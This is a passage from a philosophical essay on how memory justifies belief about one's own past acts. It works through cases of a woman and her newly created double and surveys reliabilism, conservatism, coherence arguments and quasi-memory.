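Nora is harder for a reliabilist to classify. Her memory had no earlier belief to work on, so her belief that she posted a letter came from whatever made her. Suppose her maker copied Ruth's mind. This is a good way to give Nora true beliefs about Plato or the boiling point of water, because those facts are the same for both of them, but a very poor way to give her true beliefs about her own past. A reliabilist might say Nora is justified in believing that Plato taught Aristotle but not in believing that she posted a letter.

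But one could also say that Nora believes whatever she seems to remember, as everyone does. This works well for most people and badly for her. Her belief may be justified if a reliabilist counts everyone's results, but not if he counts only hers. Reliabilism does not specify how broadly to describe a process, so by itself it gives no definite answer about Nora.

Critics of reliabilism will say that the answer should not depend on any of this. Nora is doing exactly what Ruth is doing, with the same things to go on, and it is hard to see what she could do better. A reliabilist can agree that Nora is not to blame, but will add that justification is supposed to have some connection with truth, and that a person can do her best and still lack that connection.

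### Forgotten defeat

The second problem about forgetting concerns beliefs that were unreasonable from the start. McGrath imagines a father who believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because his six-year-old son told him so. The father had good reason to doubt the boy, so he should not have believed him. (Hannibal died more than thirty years before that war began.) Years later, the father has forgotten where the belief came from and has learned nothing new for or against it. He holds it in the same way as his true beliefs about the Punic Wars. The problem of forgotten defeat is whether he is now justified in believing it.

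The same thing can happen with beliefs about acts. Suppose Ruth had not posted the letter, but on Tuesday night she talked herself into believing she had because she did not want to go out again in the rain. A few months later, she has forgotten talking herself into it and has only the belief and a mental image of the postbox.

If Pollock is right, Ruth is now justified, and so is the father if he seems to remember the fact about Hannibal. Many philosophers find this unacceptable, a position Alexander Jackson summarizes as "garbage in, garbage out." The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who comes to believe, for no reason, that President Kennedy loved green tea. It would be strange if her belief were unjustified today and became justified tomorrow only because she had kept it overnight.

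Preservationists who accept anti-generativism avoid this result, because the father had no justification for memory to keep. Most reliabilists avoid it too, because the belief his memory started with was unjustified. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that a person might keep an unjustified belief and also, separately, reconstruct the same belief by a reliable process of recollection. Reliabilists would then have to count the belief as justified despite its bad origin.

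The older entry also compares the father to someone who owes a hundred dollars, spends the money frivolously, and then says he is not at fault because he can't pay now. Nobody would accept this excuse, and in the same way, it is not enough for a believer to do the best he can now. But the debtor knows that he owed the money and wasted it, whereas the father has no idea that anything went wrong. A closer comparison is someone who has honestly forgotten the debt, and it is much less obvious that he does anything wrong by not paying.

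McGrath argues that the father is rational to keep his belief. If he weren't, he should presumably give it up. But to him it is no different from his belief that there were three Punic Wars, so he would have to abandon one and keep the other without being able to give any reason, or else abandon most of what he knows about history. Sinan Dogramaci makes a similar point in *Forget and Forgive* (2015). If the father's belief is irrational and he has no reason to revise it, he would be irrational whether he kept it or revised it for no reason.

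One reply is that the father is blameless but not rational. Someone who has never learned what is wrong with the gambler's fallacy may blamelessly believe that a coin is due to land heads, but the belief is still irrational. McGrath answers that this gambler still has his reasoning in mind and could find the mistake with ordinary care. The father's mistake was to trust a six-year-old, and he can't discover it from anything still in his mind.

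McGrath's argument is convincing about what the father should do now, but less convincing as a defence of the belief. Whether he should keep the belief is a separate question from whether he holds it on a good basis, and forgetting a bad basis does not supply a good one. Much of the disagreement about forgotten defeat may arise because some philosophers are answering the first question and others the second.

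### Huemer's dualistic theory

Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, looked for a theory that would avoid the problems on both sides. He rejected what he considered the three most natural accounts of how memory justifies belief. The first is that memory justifies belief because people believe their memories to be reliable, the second is that a memory experience provides a new foundation for a belief, and the third is that memory merely preserves the belief's original justification.

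The second of these accounts seems to make beliefs too easy to strengthen. Suppose a mathematician has a complete proof of a theorem in front of her and also remembers that the theorem is true. If remembering provides new support, she has more justification than the proof alone gave her, although she has learned nothing. In reply to a similar objection, McGrath says that two sources of support need not add up to more support than one. Likewise, a cause that is enough to produce an effect need not make the effect greater when another sufficient cause is already present.

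Huemer's own theory is *dualistic* because it separates forming a belief from keeping it. In McGrath's summary, a belief kept in memory is justified if and only if the person formed it properly and has maintained it properly since. Seeming to remember something can be a proper way to form a new belief, but it cannot justify an old one that the person formed badly.

This allows Huemer to count both women as justified, though for different reasons. Ruth formed her belief by watching the letter drop and has kept it since. Nora's belief is new, and her seeming to remember supports it. The father's belief about Hannibal is neither new nor properly formed, so it remains unjustified. Most people would probably give the same answers if they considered the cases one at a time.

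To combine the cases, suppose that a duplicate of the father comes into existence now, with the same belief about Hannibal and the same feeling of remembering it. The duplicate's belief is justified, because he has just acquired it in a way that Huemer allows. The father's belief is not, although he has the same mind and his other memories, unlike the duplicate's, mostly come from a real past. Huemer's theory therefore has the uncomfortable implication that the father would be justified in this belief if he had no past.

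### Believing as a reason to go on believing

McGrath's own view is *epistemic conservatism*, which holds that a person who believes something is prima facie rational to go on believing it. The father may keep his belief about Hannibal because he has it and has no special reason to give it up. He does not need to remember his evidence or have a feeling of remembering.

The obvious objection to conservatism is that it lets a person make a belief rational just by adopting it. Suppose a gambler concludes from a run of tails that heads is due. He had no good reason to believe this beforehand, but once he believes it, conservatism seems to allow him to continue. McGrath replies that a reason for doubt can defeat a belief even if the believer hasn't noticed it, as long as he could construct it from what he has in mind by ordinary thinking. The gambler could construct such a reason. The logician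 Gottlob Frege could not reasonably have been expected to find the contradiction that Russell discovered in his system, because finding it took brilliance, so Frege was rational to believe his axioms until Russell wrote to him.

Nora's case raises a different difficulty for conservatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Ric and his newly created mental twin, Vic. When Vic first exists, he has no past beliefs, so conservatism does not explain why any of his beliefs are justified. A moment later, they are prima facie justified because he has held them for a moment, even if nothing in his mind has changed. The same would be true of Nora. A conservative could reply that his theory is only about whether to keep a belief, but he would then need another theory to explain why Nora's beliefs are justified at the start. Pollock's theory would explain this, but a conservative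 who accepts it may not need conservatism to explain why her beliefs are justified afterwards.

### The access-internalist case against preservationism

Internalism requires that a person's justification depend on her mind. *Access internalism* also requires that she be in a position to know about that justification by reflection. Laurence BonJour supported this with the case of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but to Norman it is no better than a hunch, and it seems unreasonable for him to hold it.

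Access internalists offer a similar case about memory. A man learned the date of Goethe's death from a good source, and his excellent memory has retained it. But nothing he remembers ever feels remembered, and he has no evidence about whether his memory is reliable. When a friend asks when Goethe died, the right date comes to mind and he is completely confident of it, though he can give no reason for trusting it. Although he cannot tell this belief from a guess, preservationism implies that it is justified, because he was justified when he learned the date and has believed it ever since.

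The man cannot tell whether such beliefs come from memory or from guesswork, so he should at least suspend judgment about whether their source is reliable. But it is irrational to be certain of a date while suspending judgment about whether that certainty comes from anything reliable. Rinard's investor has a similar conflict, since he believes that the market will rise while believing that his evidence does not justify that belief.

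A preservationist could reply that he claims only *prima facie* justification for the belief, and that the man may have a reason to doubt it. Most people know how it feels to remember something, so they should be suspicious of an answer that comes to mind without this feeling. This reply does not work for a man who has never had the feeling and does not expect it. In his case, a preservationist probably has to accept that the belief is justified and say that it only looks like a guess.

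Access internalists also need to explain forgotten evidence, since preservationism gets much of its appeal from explaining it easily. Some rely on apparent memories, as Pollock does, and add that beliefs in memory can support one another. For example, a belief about Napoleon may rest on a stored belief that a teacher once taught it. Nora has the same apparent memories and stored beliefs as Ruth, so access internalists of this kind have to count both women as justified or neither. On their view, Nora can be justified even though her stored beliefs about her teachers are false, because she must be in a position to know that she has justification, but need not know that her memories are accurate.

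Another objection to preservationism comes from psychology. Most psychologists now think that memory rebuilds experiences rather than storing them unchanged, and that it often adds information. If Ruth's present belief about her errand includes a detail that she never noticed on Tuesday, she had no justified belief about that detail for memory to preserve. Preservationists can still explain why the unchanged parts of her belief are justified, but they need another explanation for the rest. Reliabilists can provide one if rebuilding is usually accurate, as Kourken Michaelian has argued. Access internalists can appeal to the apparent memory itself, whether its content is old or new.

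Preservationism also seems to have the odd consequence that recalling something dimly can leave a person less justified in believing it than not recalling it at all. Suppose Ruth tries to recall whether she posted the letter and nothing comes to mind. Preservationism seems to leave her justification at full strength, provided that the belief is still stored in her memory. But if she recalls posting it only dimly, it is natural to think that her justification should be weaker.

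Access internalism has difficulties of its own, especially with young children. A three-year-old can reasonably believe that she had porridge for breakfast before she can reflect on what supports this belief. An access internalist can answer that the child is in a position to know what supports it, even though she lacks the skill to work it out. This reply preserves the theory, but it makes access much less like something a real person can do.

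### Remembering as a form of knowing

A different tradition starts with remembering itself. Norman Malcolm, Timothy Williamson and others have defended the *epistemic theory of memory*, on which a person who remembers that something is so knows that it is so. Some supporters go further and say that she knows it now because she knew it before. Since no one can know something false, no one can remember something false either, so Nora does not remember posting a letter. On the stronger version, she does not even remember that Plato taught Aristotle, because she never knew it before, though her belief is true.

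The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument from ordinary speech for the view that remembering is a kind of knowing. It sounds incoherent to say that Sally remembers that she has visited Rhode Island but does not know that she has. The view would easily explain this, because the second half of the sentence would deny what the first half implies.

Robert Audi and Sven Bernecker have offered counterexamples to the epistemic theory in which a person seems to keep a memory but lose knowledge. Suppose that Ruth's friends show her convincing faked evidence that she spent all of Tuesday in bed. She stubbornly goes on believing that she posted the letter that day, and she is right. But she now has strong reason to doubt it, so she no longer knows it. On the epistemic theory, she has therefore stopped remembering it too. This is hard to accept, because she has not forgotten anything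 and has only learned something misleading. Defenders of the theory reply that it is unclear whether she still remembers, and so far the dispute has mostly been a conflict of intuitions about such cases.

Whichever side is right, the epistemic theory does not settle whether Nora's belief is justified. It implies that she lacks knowledge, but people can be justified in believing things they do not know.

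### What still divides the theories

None of these theories treats an apparent memory as a guarantee that the act took place. For Pollock and the access internalists, an apparent memory supports a belief that may be false. Preservationists allow that a belief formed on good grounds may be false, and reliabilists allow the same for a belief formed by a process that usually works. On the epistemic theory, remembering something guarantees that it is true, but a person can seem to remember something without actually remembering it.

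The theories disagree about when the belief is justified, as the two test cases show:

| Theory | Nora's belief that she posted a letter | The father's belief about Hannibal |
|---|---|---|
| Pollock's view | justified | justified, if he seems to recollect it |
| Preservationism with anti-generativism | not justified | not justified |
| Process reliabilism | depends on how one describes the process | usually not justified |
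| Huemer's dualistic theory | justified | not justified |
| Epistemic conservatism | justified after the first moment | justified |
| Access internalism based on apparent memories | justified | justified, if he seems to remember it |
| Epistemic theory of memory | not knowledge; justification left open | not knowledge; justification left open |

Most of these differences reflect a disagreement about whether the past can affect justification directly. On a *time-slice* theory, a person's justification at a given time depends only on how things are at that time. Her past can affect it only by changing what she can base her beliefs on then. On a *historical* theory, two people who are exactly alike now can differ in justification because of what happened earlier. Weatherson defends a historical theory of evidence, which shows that someone can think the past matters without being a reliabilist.

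Thomas Kelly argues for the historical side with an example of two diners, each working out a 20 percent tip. One has a bill of $15.50 and correctly gets $3.10. The other has a bill of $13.50, makes a mistake, and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the amount of the bill, which leaves their minds alike in every relevant way. Kelly thinks that only the first diner is justified in believing that 20 percent of her bill is $3.10, and a time-slice theorist has to deny this.

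Time-slice theorists can reply by considering the diners before they start reasoning. One is about to reason well and the other badly, but nobody thinks this already affects what they are justified in believing. If future reasoning cannot directly affect justification, it is fair to ask why past reasoning can. The natural answer is that past reasoning causes present beliefs and future reasoning does not. This explains how the first diner's good reasoning produced her belief, but a time-slice theorist will say it does not show that she now has any better reason to hold it than the second diner has.

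## Whether memory can be checked without relying on memory

According to several theories of justification, Ruth can be justified in believing that she posted her letter even if she hasn't shown that her memory is reliable. She might still want to show that it is. Someone who doubts a bathroom scale can test it with a known weight, and Ruth could try something similar with her memory.

Suppose Ruth argues that her memory has nearly always been right before. Last month she seemed to remember locking the back door, went to look, and found it locked. In the spring she seemed to remember a friend's birthday, and the friend confirmed the date. But these checks are over, so she has to rely on her memory to use them as evidence for it. In the case of the door, she has to remember that she had the apparent memory, that she went to look, and what she found. To claim that failures were rare, she also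 has to trust that she hasn't forgotten most of them.

Checking memory against written records still relies on memory. Suppose Ruth noted every check of her memory in a diary and now counts 200 successes and 3 failures. She can see the pages, but to learn anything from them she must know what the words mean, which she learned years ago. She must also believe that people usually write diary entries soon after the events, that ink stays where it is, and that the handwriting is her own. Her grounds for all of this come from past experience. Asking a friend relies on memory too, since she has to remember who the friend is and why he is worth asking. The lecture notes *Epistemology Notes* list memory, testimony, and traces such as films and books as sources of belief about the past, and then add chains of these sources. Almost any use of a diary is such a chain.

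Even counting the entries takes long enough that, by the last page, Ruth is relying on memory for the total so far. As Ali Hasan explains in *The Reliability of Memory*, Laurence BonJour held more generally that people need memory to assemble and keep track of the grounds for all but their simplest beliefs. BonJour conceded that this leaves us, in a way, with scepticism about memory.

A check that uses memory still has some value, because memory could fail it. Richard Fumerton imagines a culture that treats the eight ball, a toy that answers questions at random, as a guide to the truth. A sceptic asks the eight ball whether it is reliable, and it answers "No." Believers in the eight ball then have a problem, even though the sceptic distrusts the source of that answer. If it had answered "Yes," nobody should have been impressed. If Ruth's apparent memories constantly contradicted one another,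 she would likewise have reason to distrust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a poor fit among recollections might remove justification that memory would otherwise provide. It is harder to say what a good fit can add.

### Lewis on agreeing memories

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that agreement among memories could add a great deal to their credibility. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he compared memories to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness alone may deserve little confidence. Their agreement is unsurprising if they are telling the truth, but they could tell so many false stories that it would be a remarkable coincidence if several hit on the same one. Lewis likened this coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large number several times in a row.

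Suppose Ruth has three apparent memories of her errand: the envelope dropping into the postbox, the sound it made, and walking home empty-handed. Let each have the likelihood ratio of 18 from the original calculation about the letter. If the three are independent, their ratios multiply:

18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832

A prior probability of 0.5 then rises to 5,832/5,833, or about 0.9998. Much weaker memories would also be sufficient if there were enough of them. A set of 31 independent memories that agreed would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.95, even if each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

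Independence here means that if we know whether Ruth posted the letter, having one of the memories doesn't change the probability of having the others. Lewis also required each memory to have some credibility of its own, however slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his view that without such a presumption in their favour, no amount of agreement would make memories credible. A memory with no credibility of its own has a ratio of 1, so multiplying the odds by the ratios of any number of such memories leaves the odds unchanged.

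In 1985 BonJour, who then held that agreement among beliefs is enough to justify them, argued that Lewis had misread his own example. BonJour thought that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, the only explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if none of them was credible to begin with. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and in 2002 Erik Olsson gave a more general proof that Lewis was right, given this understanding of independence and credibility. If each witness is as likely to accuse John when he is innocent as when he is guilty, then it is equally improbable in both cases that they will all accuse him, so their agreement is not evidence of his guilt.

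### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer later decided that his refutation was mistaken. He proposed that a memory lacks credibility of its own if it does not make the claim more probable when the other memory is missing. His new test for independence requires that, once Ruth has one memory, she is more likely to have the other if she posted the letter than if she did not. He showed that both conditions can hold while agreement between the memories still makes it more probable that she posted the letter.

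Here is an illustration with 200 people, half of whom posted a letter. Each may have a memory of the envelope dropping, a memory of the sound, both or neither:

| | Posted the letter | Did not post it |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories | 30 | 10 |
| Only the envelope | 20 | 20 |
| Only the sound | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 30 | 50 |

Someone who remembers the envelope and finds she has no memory of the sound is no better off than before, because 20 people in each group are in her position. Someone with both memories has a probability of 30 out of 40, or 0.75. So agreement between the two memories seems to produce credibility from nothing.

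But suppose someone has noticed only that she remembers the envelope, and hasn't yet considered the sound. Fifty of the people who posted a letter have that memory, and so do 30 of those who didn't, so her probability is already 50 out of 80, or about 0.63. Whenever one memory is no evidence in the absence of the other, but the two together are evidence, having the first must raise the probability before anyone checks for the second. So the memories do have some credibility of their own, in Lewis's sense. The encyclopedia also points out that Huemer showed only that his conditions are compatible with a boost from agreement, not that they produce one.

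Ted Poston offers a more radical defence of BonJour, arguing that the result is a product of the probabilistic framework and does not apply to theories on which beliefs support one another by explaining one another. This may save some form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, but it gives up the probabilistic framework that made the witness example persuasive. Lewis has a better reply, which is to accept the result. He never claimed that agreement could create credibility, and Pollock's view of apparent memories could supply the small amount of credibility he needs. The drawback is that Ruth has to trust each memory a little before checking it against the others.

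### How much agreement can add

Lewis wanted agreement to make memories credible enough to rely on, not just slightly more credible. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, found that this stronger claim depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that possibilities should be given equal probabilities if there is no reason to favour any of them. Lewis makes a similar assumption in his remark about the marbles, where he treats all the false stories as equally likely.

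To see what agreement can do on this assumption, suppose Ruth certainly posted her letter in one of her town's postboxes, each equally probable at the start, and has two independent apparent memories of which one it was. Each memory has some chance of being connected to the event, in which case it shows the right box. Otherwise it shows a box at random. If both memories show the same box, the probability that she used it is as follows:

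| Chance that each memory is connected | 10 postboxes | 100 postboxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Agreement makes the answer nearly certain when the memories are good, but when they are bad it only raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.12, or from 0.01 to 0.04, and Ruth would be foolish to rely on it. The table also overstates the value of agreement because it treats false memories as random, which they seldom are. If Ruth walks past the box on the corner every day, perhaps 90 percent of her unconnected memories will be of that box. Two unconnected memories would then agree on it 81 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if they were random in a town of ten boxes.

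The table also illustrates a broader criticism. Agreement about one box in a hundred is more striking than agreement about one in ten. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, discusses a measure that reflects this, which Tomoji Shogenji had introduced. The coherence of two claims A and B is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

When the two claims are the same, this measure of coherence equals 1/P(A), which is 10 in the smaller town and 100 in the larger one. The more coherent pair is more likely to be true if the memories are good, but less likely if they are bad. In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used a reversal of this kind to prove a general result about measures of coherence that depend only on the probabilities of the claims themselves. No such measure can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even if the reports are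 independent and equally credible. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 by a different route.

These results count less against Lewis than they seem to, because they compare one set of reports with another. Ruth wants to know whether her memories are more credible together than apart, and they are in all four cells of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, on almost every established measure, the more coherent set was usually the more probable. Agreement therefore does support the memories, though modestly, provided that they are independent.

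### One source for all three memories

Ruth's memories are probably not independent. All three are hers and concern the same five minutes. If she rehearsed the errand in her mind while lying in bed, that one rehearsal could have produced her memories of the envelope, the sound and the walk home.

Deliberate tampering makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose again that there is a probability of 0.2 that someone has implanted Ruth's memories, whether or not she posted the letter, and that the implanter always supplies all three. Without an implant, the three are independent. If she posted the letter, the probability that she has all three is:

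0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.783

If she did not post it, the probability is:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.200

The likelihood ratio is about 3.9, and the probability that she posted the letter is about 0.80. With one memory and the same chance of tampering, it was 0.79. The two extra memories almost rule out ordinary error as the source of all three, but they are not evidence against tampering, because an implanter would have supplied them anyway.

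Adding still more memories lowers the probability, to about 0.71 with ten that agree and about 0.60 with twenty. A real errand leaves each memory with a probability of only 0.9, so only about 12 percent of people who posted a letter would have all twenty without an implanter, while an implanter always supplies the full set. A large, complete set of memories is therefore evidence of tampering. Because the implanter acts regardless of what Ruth did, the probability falls back towards the 0.5 she started with.

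Tampering does less damage when the sources are separate. If each of the three memories had its own 0.2 chance of being implanted, independently of the others, the probability that she posted the letter would be about 0.98. If the memories share a source, evidence that the implanter can't influence also helps. Suppose the landlord, whom the implanter can't influence, says that the letter arrived, and his word also has a ratio of 18. Together with the three memories, this raises the probability to about 0.99.

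Olsson observes that a well-composed novel can be more coherent than reality, although it is usually not true. Nobody takes the agreement between chapter 3 and chapter 12 as evidence that the events took place, because one author wrote both. For the same reason, agreement among Ruth's memories is weak evidence about her errand if a single source could have produced them all.

### Hasan's argument from the present moment

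Comparing memories in this way takes time, so Ruth has to rely on memory while she does it. Hasan looks for an argument that needs no memory. It uses only what a person is aware of in the *specious present*, the short stretch of time that she experiences as now. For example, someone may hear the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony within a single specious present.

The idea goes back to the economist Roy Harrod, who argued in 1942 that some predictions come true within the specious present. If memory is informative, Ruth can predict that the chairs around her will still be there in a moment and that a flash of lightning will be gone. She is aware of each prediction and its success together, so she does not have to remember making it. Harrod took this success to be strong evidence that memory is informative, since countless other things might have happened. He also held that the longer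 a pattern has lasted, the more likely it is to continue for a while.

Robert Coburn used that last claim against Harrod in 1960. Suppose Ruth hears a sound and seems to remember that it has been going on for several minutes. It might instead have been starting and stopping every ten minutes for the past ten hours, with the latest burst beginning thirty seconds ago, in which case her memory would be wrong. But this on-and-off pattern would have lasted much longer than several minutes, so by Harrod's rule the present sound supports the pattern more strongly than it supports her memory.

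Hasan answers Coburn by treating the apparent memory as part of what needs explaining. His argument runs as follows, with Ruth as the one who gives it:

1. Ruth seems to remember hearing crickets for some time, right up to the present.
2. She hears chirping now.
3. If her apparent memory is correct, she should expect to hear chirping, because patterns of experience tend to continue. If it is not, chirping is only one of endlessly many experiences she might have had.
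4. So the match between what she seems to remember and what she hears is probably not a coincidence. The best explanation is that she did hear chirping before, and that this caused her apparent memory.
5. If there is such a connection, it would probably have made her memory correct whatever she had heard. So her apparent memories in general are likely to be correct.

Coburn's ten-hour pattern explains why Ruth hears a sound, but not why the sound fits what she seems to remember. The argument is only about her experiences and makes no claim about what causes them, so it makes no difference that Hasan's own crickets turned out to be frogs.

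To support step 5, Hasan imagines thinking of a number between zero and a billion, which Raymond then correctly names as 801,044,193. This one success is a good reason to believe that Raymond would have been right about other numbers too. One might object that a single success proves very little. If Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, felt that the President was in New York and the television news confirmed it, he would hardly be justified in concluding that he is clairvoyant. Hasan replies that Norman's background knowledge makes New York a fairly likely place for the President to be. A person who sets aside all background knowledge can't narrow down the possible experiences in this way, so a match is much more surprising.

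Raymond's success makes luck very improbable, but as Hasan notes, he may have either read the person's mind or influenced it, and both explanations predict his success equally well. Likewise, the match between Ruth's memory and the chirping counts against coincidence, but not against a deceiver who produced both. Hasan rejects the deceiver as a more complicated explanation, because it requires one connection between the deceiver and Ruth's memory and another between the deceiver and her present experience. If her memory is genuine, only the connection between her past experience and her memory is needed, since the tendency of patterns to continue accounts for her present experience.

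This is a reason to give the deceiver a low initial probability, which may be enough if the deceiver is merely imagined. It would not help Ruth if she knew that implanters had reached a fifth of the people in her position, because simplicity does not outweigh knowledge of how often something happens.

### Whether anyone can hold the argument in mind at once

If Ruth needs memory to follow the argument, then the argument is as circular as her appeal to the locked door. BonJour objected that generalising from particular successes requires remembering them. Hasan avoids this by using only one success, but Ruth must still keep several things in mind together: the match, the proposed explanation, a reason to think that it explains the match, and a reason to prefer it to deception. Hasan reports Jack Lyons's worry that these are already four items, some with several parts, and that psychologists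 have estimated that people can attend to only about four things at once. Hasan answers that people can group items into larger chunks and that the experiments mostly concern short-term memory, not the limits of awareness. But he allows that findings about attention could defeat his argument.

Hasan accepts that the words and concepts in the argument also come from memory, but denies that this makes the argument circular. If God had just put the concept of a circle into someone's mind, she could still see that circles have no corners, and her justification would not depend on where she got the concept. This reply seems right about concepts, but it helps less with step 4, where Ruth must weigh one explanation against another. If that takes longer than the specious present, she will finish with only an apparent memory of having weighed them.

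Huemer also objected that Ruth would have to use the argument every time she relied on a memory. Remembering that she had once proved her memory reliable would not be enough, because trusting that recollection would require the proof again. Hasan thinks it is enough that the argument is available to her whenever she wants it. That is plausible if the argument is short enough to run through in a moment. The longer arguments by which he hopes to increase her confidence later would not be available in the same way.

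### Whether the argument rules out a created world

If Nora, Ruth's newly created double, hears crickets and seems to remember hearing them for several minutes, she can go through Hasan's argument just as Ruth can. Her starting points are both true, but her conclusion about the crickets is false. This does not refute Hasan, since he does not claim to offer proof, but it means his argument could at most show that Nora's situation is improbable.

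The five-minute hypothesis is more awkward. If the world began five minutes ago with crickets already chirping, Ruth has really been hearing them for five minutes. Her memory of the last few minutes is correct because her experience caused it. Every step about the crickets then works, but the generalisation in step 5 fails because all her older apparent memories are false. A match between the present and the last few minutes is equally probable whether the world is five minutes or billions of years old, so it is not evidence for either age.

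Hasan's musical examples concern the more distant past. When Ruth recognises a song and it continues as she expects, the best explanation may be that she heard it years ago. A created world would need to contain both the song and an expectation that fits it. A defender of Hasan could say that this makes the created-world hypothesis complicated, because it has to include millions of such matches without the history that would explain them. This objection is stronger than the one based on the crickets, but it takes more than a moment to appreciate, and it depends on Ruth having noticed many matches in the past.

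Ruth's memory of posting the letter on Tuesday is harder to check than her memory of hearing chirping. The memory of chirping leads her to expect more chirping, but the memory of posting the letter does not lead her to expect any particular experience today, except perhaps finding her coat pocket empty. To treat an empty pocket as confirmation, she would have to know that envelopes stay where people leave them and that nobody else has been through her coat.

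## How a person can seem to remember an act that was not theirs

If Ruth seems to remember posting a letter, her apparent memory supports both the claim that somebody posted it and the claim that she was the one who did. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Her sister might have posted the letter while Ruth was in bed with a fever, though Ruth now seems to remember walking to the postbox herself.

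### What ties a memory to a past experience

Martin and Deutscher's "Remembering" (1966), which set out the causal theory of memory, describes a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard in great detail and believes he has invented all of it. His parents recognise it as one he saw once as a small child. If the resemblance is too close to be an accident, it seems that he is remembering the farmyard, although he does not believe he is remembering and nothing about the scene strikes him as past. This is remembering because seeing the farmyard led to his painting it.

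An experience can cause a later state that is not a memory of it. Martin and Deutscher also imagined a man who sees a car accident and describes it to a friend. A blow to the head then destroys his memory of that period, and the friend repeats the description to him. Later he forgets that the friend told him anything, but he can still describe the accident. He can do so only because he once saw it, but he is not remembering it, because the information came back to him through his friend. Their theory therefore requires a stored trace that lasts until the present and helps to produce the present state. They did not require the trace to be in the brain, and they allowed for creatures that remember as people do, but only while carrying metal boxes they receive at birth.

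Traces may be less separate from one another than this theory requires. Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that critics draw on the science of memory to argue that several past experiences can shape a single trace. If Ruth has put two hundred letters into the same postbox, her picture of an envelope dropping may draw on all of them. It would then come from things she really did, but it would be hard to say what makes it a memory of last Tuesday. She could have this picture even if she left Tuesday's letter in her coat.

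### Quasi-memory

If remembering depends on a physical trace, someone could in principle copy the trace into another person. Suppose again that Nora's maker copied Ruth's mind. Nora's apparent memory of the postbox would then come from a real errand that Ruth ran.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced a term for states like Nora's. *Persons and Their Pasts* (Shoemaker 1970) begins with a mistake that ordinary memory seems to rule out. A man who claims to remember John shouting that Johnson should be impeached may remember the incident perfectly and still be wrong that it was John, because he may have seen John's double. But if he remembers shouting it himself, he cannot have a full and accurate memory of the incident and be wrong only about who shouted. Shoemaker called the mistake about John *error through misidentification*, and held that many memories of one's own acts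 are immune to it. An exception is a woman's memory of blushing that rests on having seen a blushing face in a mirror, since the face may have been her twin's.

This immunity depends on the condition that a person can remember an event only if she was aware of it when it happened. Shoemaker considered what would follow from relaxing this condition. A person *quasi-remembers* an event if her present state corresponds in the right way to someone's awareness of it at the time, whether her own or another person's. She quasi-remembers an act *from the inside* if her state corresponds to the awareness of the person who did it, and from the outside if it corresponds to that of someone watching. Nora quasi-remembers the errand from the inside. Every detail may be accurate, but she is mistaken in thinking that she ran it.

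Shoemaker thought that in the actual world all quasi-remembering is remembering. In a world where some of it was not, people might learn very little from quasi-memories. A woman might quasi-remember writing a letter and then posting it, when in fact one person wrote it and another, who quasi-remembered writing it, posted it. Even a quasi-memory of a stone rolling down a hill could combine one observer's view of the top half of one hill with another observer's view of the bottom half of a different hill. Shoemaker added that quasi-memory would be more informative if it also required a suitable causal connection to the earlier awareness, because a continuous chain of causes would at least limit where the event could have taken place.

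John Locke held that memory connects a person with her earlier self. Bishop Butler objected that this is circular, because a person can remember only her own experiences. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* explains that later theories often try to avoid the circularity by replacing memory with quasi-memory, which does not presuppose that the experiences were one's own.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that memory does not separate what was done from who did it. Shoemaker's account suggests that Nora has the information that somebody posted a letter and mistakenly adds that it was her. But her apparent memory presents the errand as something she did, not as something an unidentified woman did. So for Evans she has an illusion about her own past, not an accurate memory of someone else's. If she learns that she is a copy, she can work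 out that someone posted a letter, but only as she might from a stranger's photograph.

One reply is that when Nora learns the truth, she loses her reason to think that she posted the letter, but can keep a reason to think that somebody did. Philosophers call this kind of mistake *wh-misidentification*. A person has grounds for believing that someone did a thing but is wrong about who, even if she never had a particular other person in mind. So Evans may be right that Nora never thought "that woman posted it, and I am that woman", but she could still be wrong about who posted it. Daniel Morgan rejects this kind of reply because he thinks it relies on Shoemaker's idea that a person could stand in a memory-like relation to someone else's past, which he considers a mistake. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends quasi-memory against a related objection from John McDowell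 by distinguishing two kinds of immunity to misidentification.

*Careers and quareers* (2009), Shoemaker's reply to another critic, Tyler Burge, describes a case that is harder to dismiss than Nora's. "Parfit people" have minds like ours, but at the age of twenty-one each of them splits in two, and only one of the two may survive. If splitting produces a new person, a thirty-year-old Parfit person never went to school, although she seems to remember it from the inside. Yet her beliefs about those school days are as well grounded as anyone's beliefs about their own, and it would be strange to call all her apparent memories of childhood an illusion.

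Another objection, from Marya Schechtman, is that a single memory moved into a stranger's head would lose some of its content, because what a memory is about depends partly on the rest of the person's mind. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that amnesia and multiple personality disorder suggest that memories do not depend so heavily on the rest of the mind. The objection does not apply to Nora's case, since her maker copied everything.

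Whichever side is right about quasi-memory, an apparent memory could be excellent evidence that an act occurred and poor evidence about who did it.

### Imagined and observed acts

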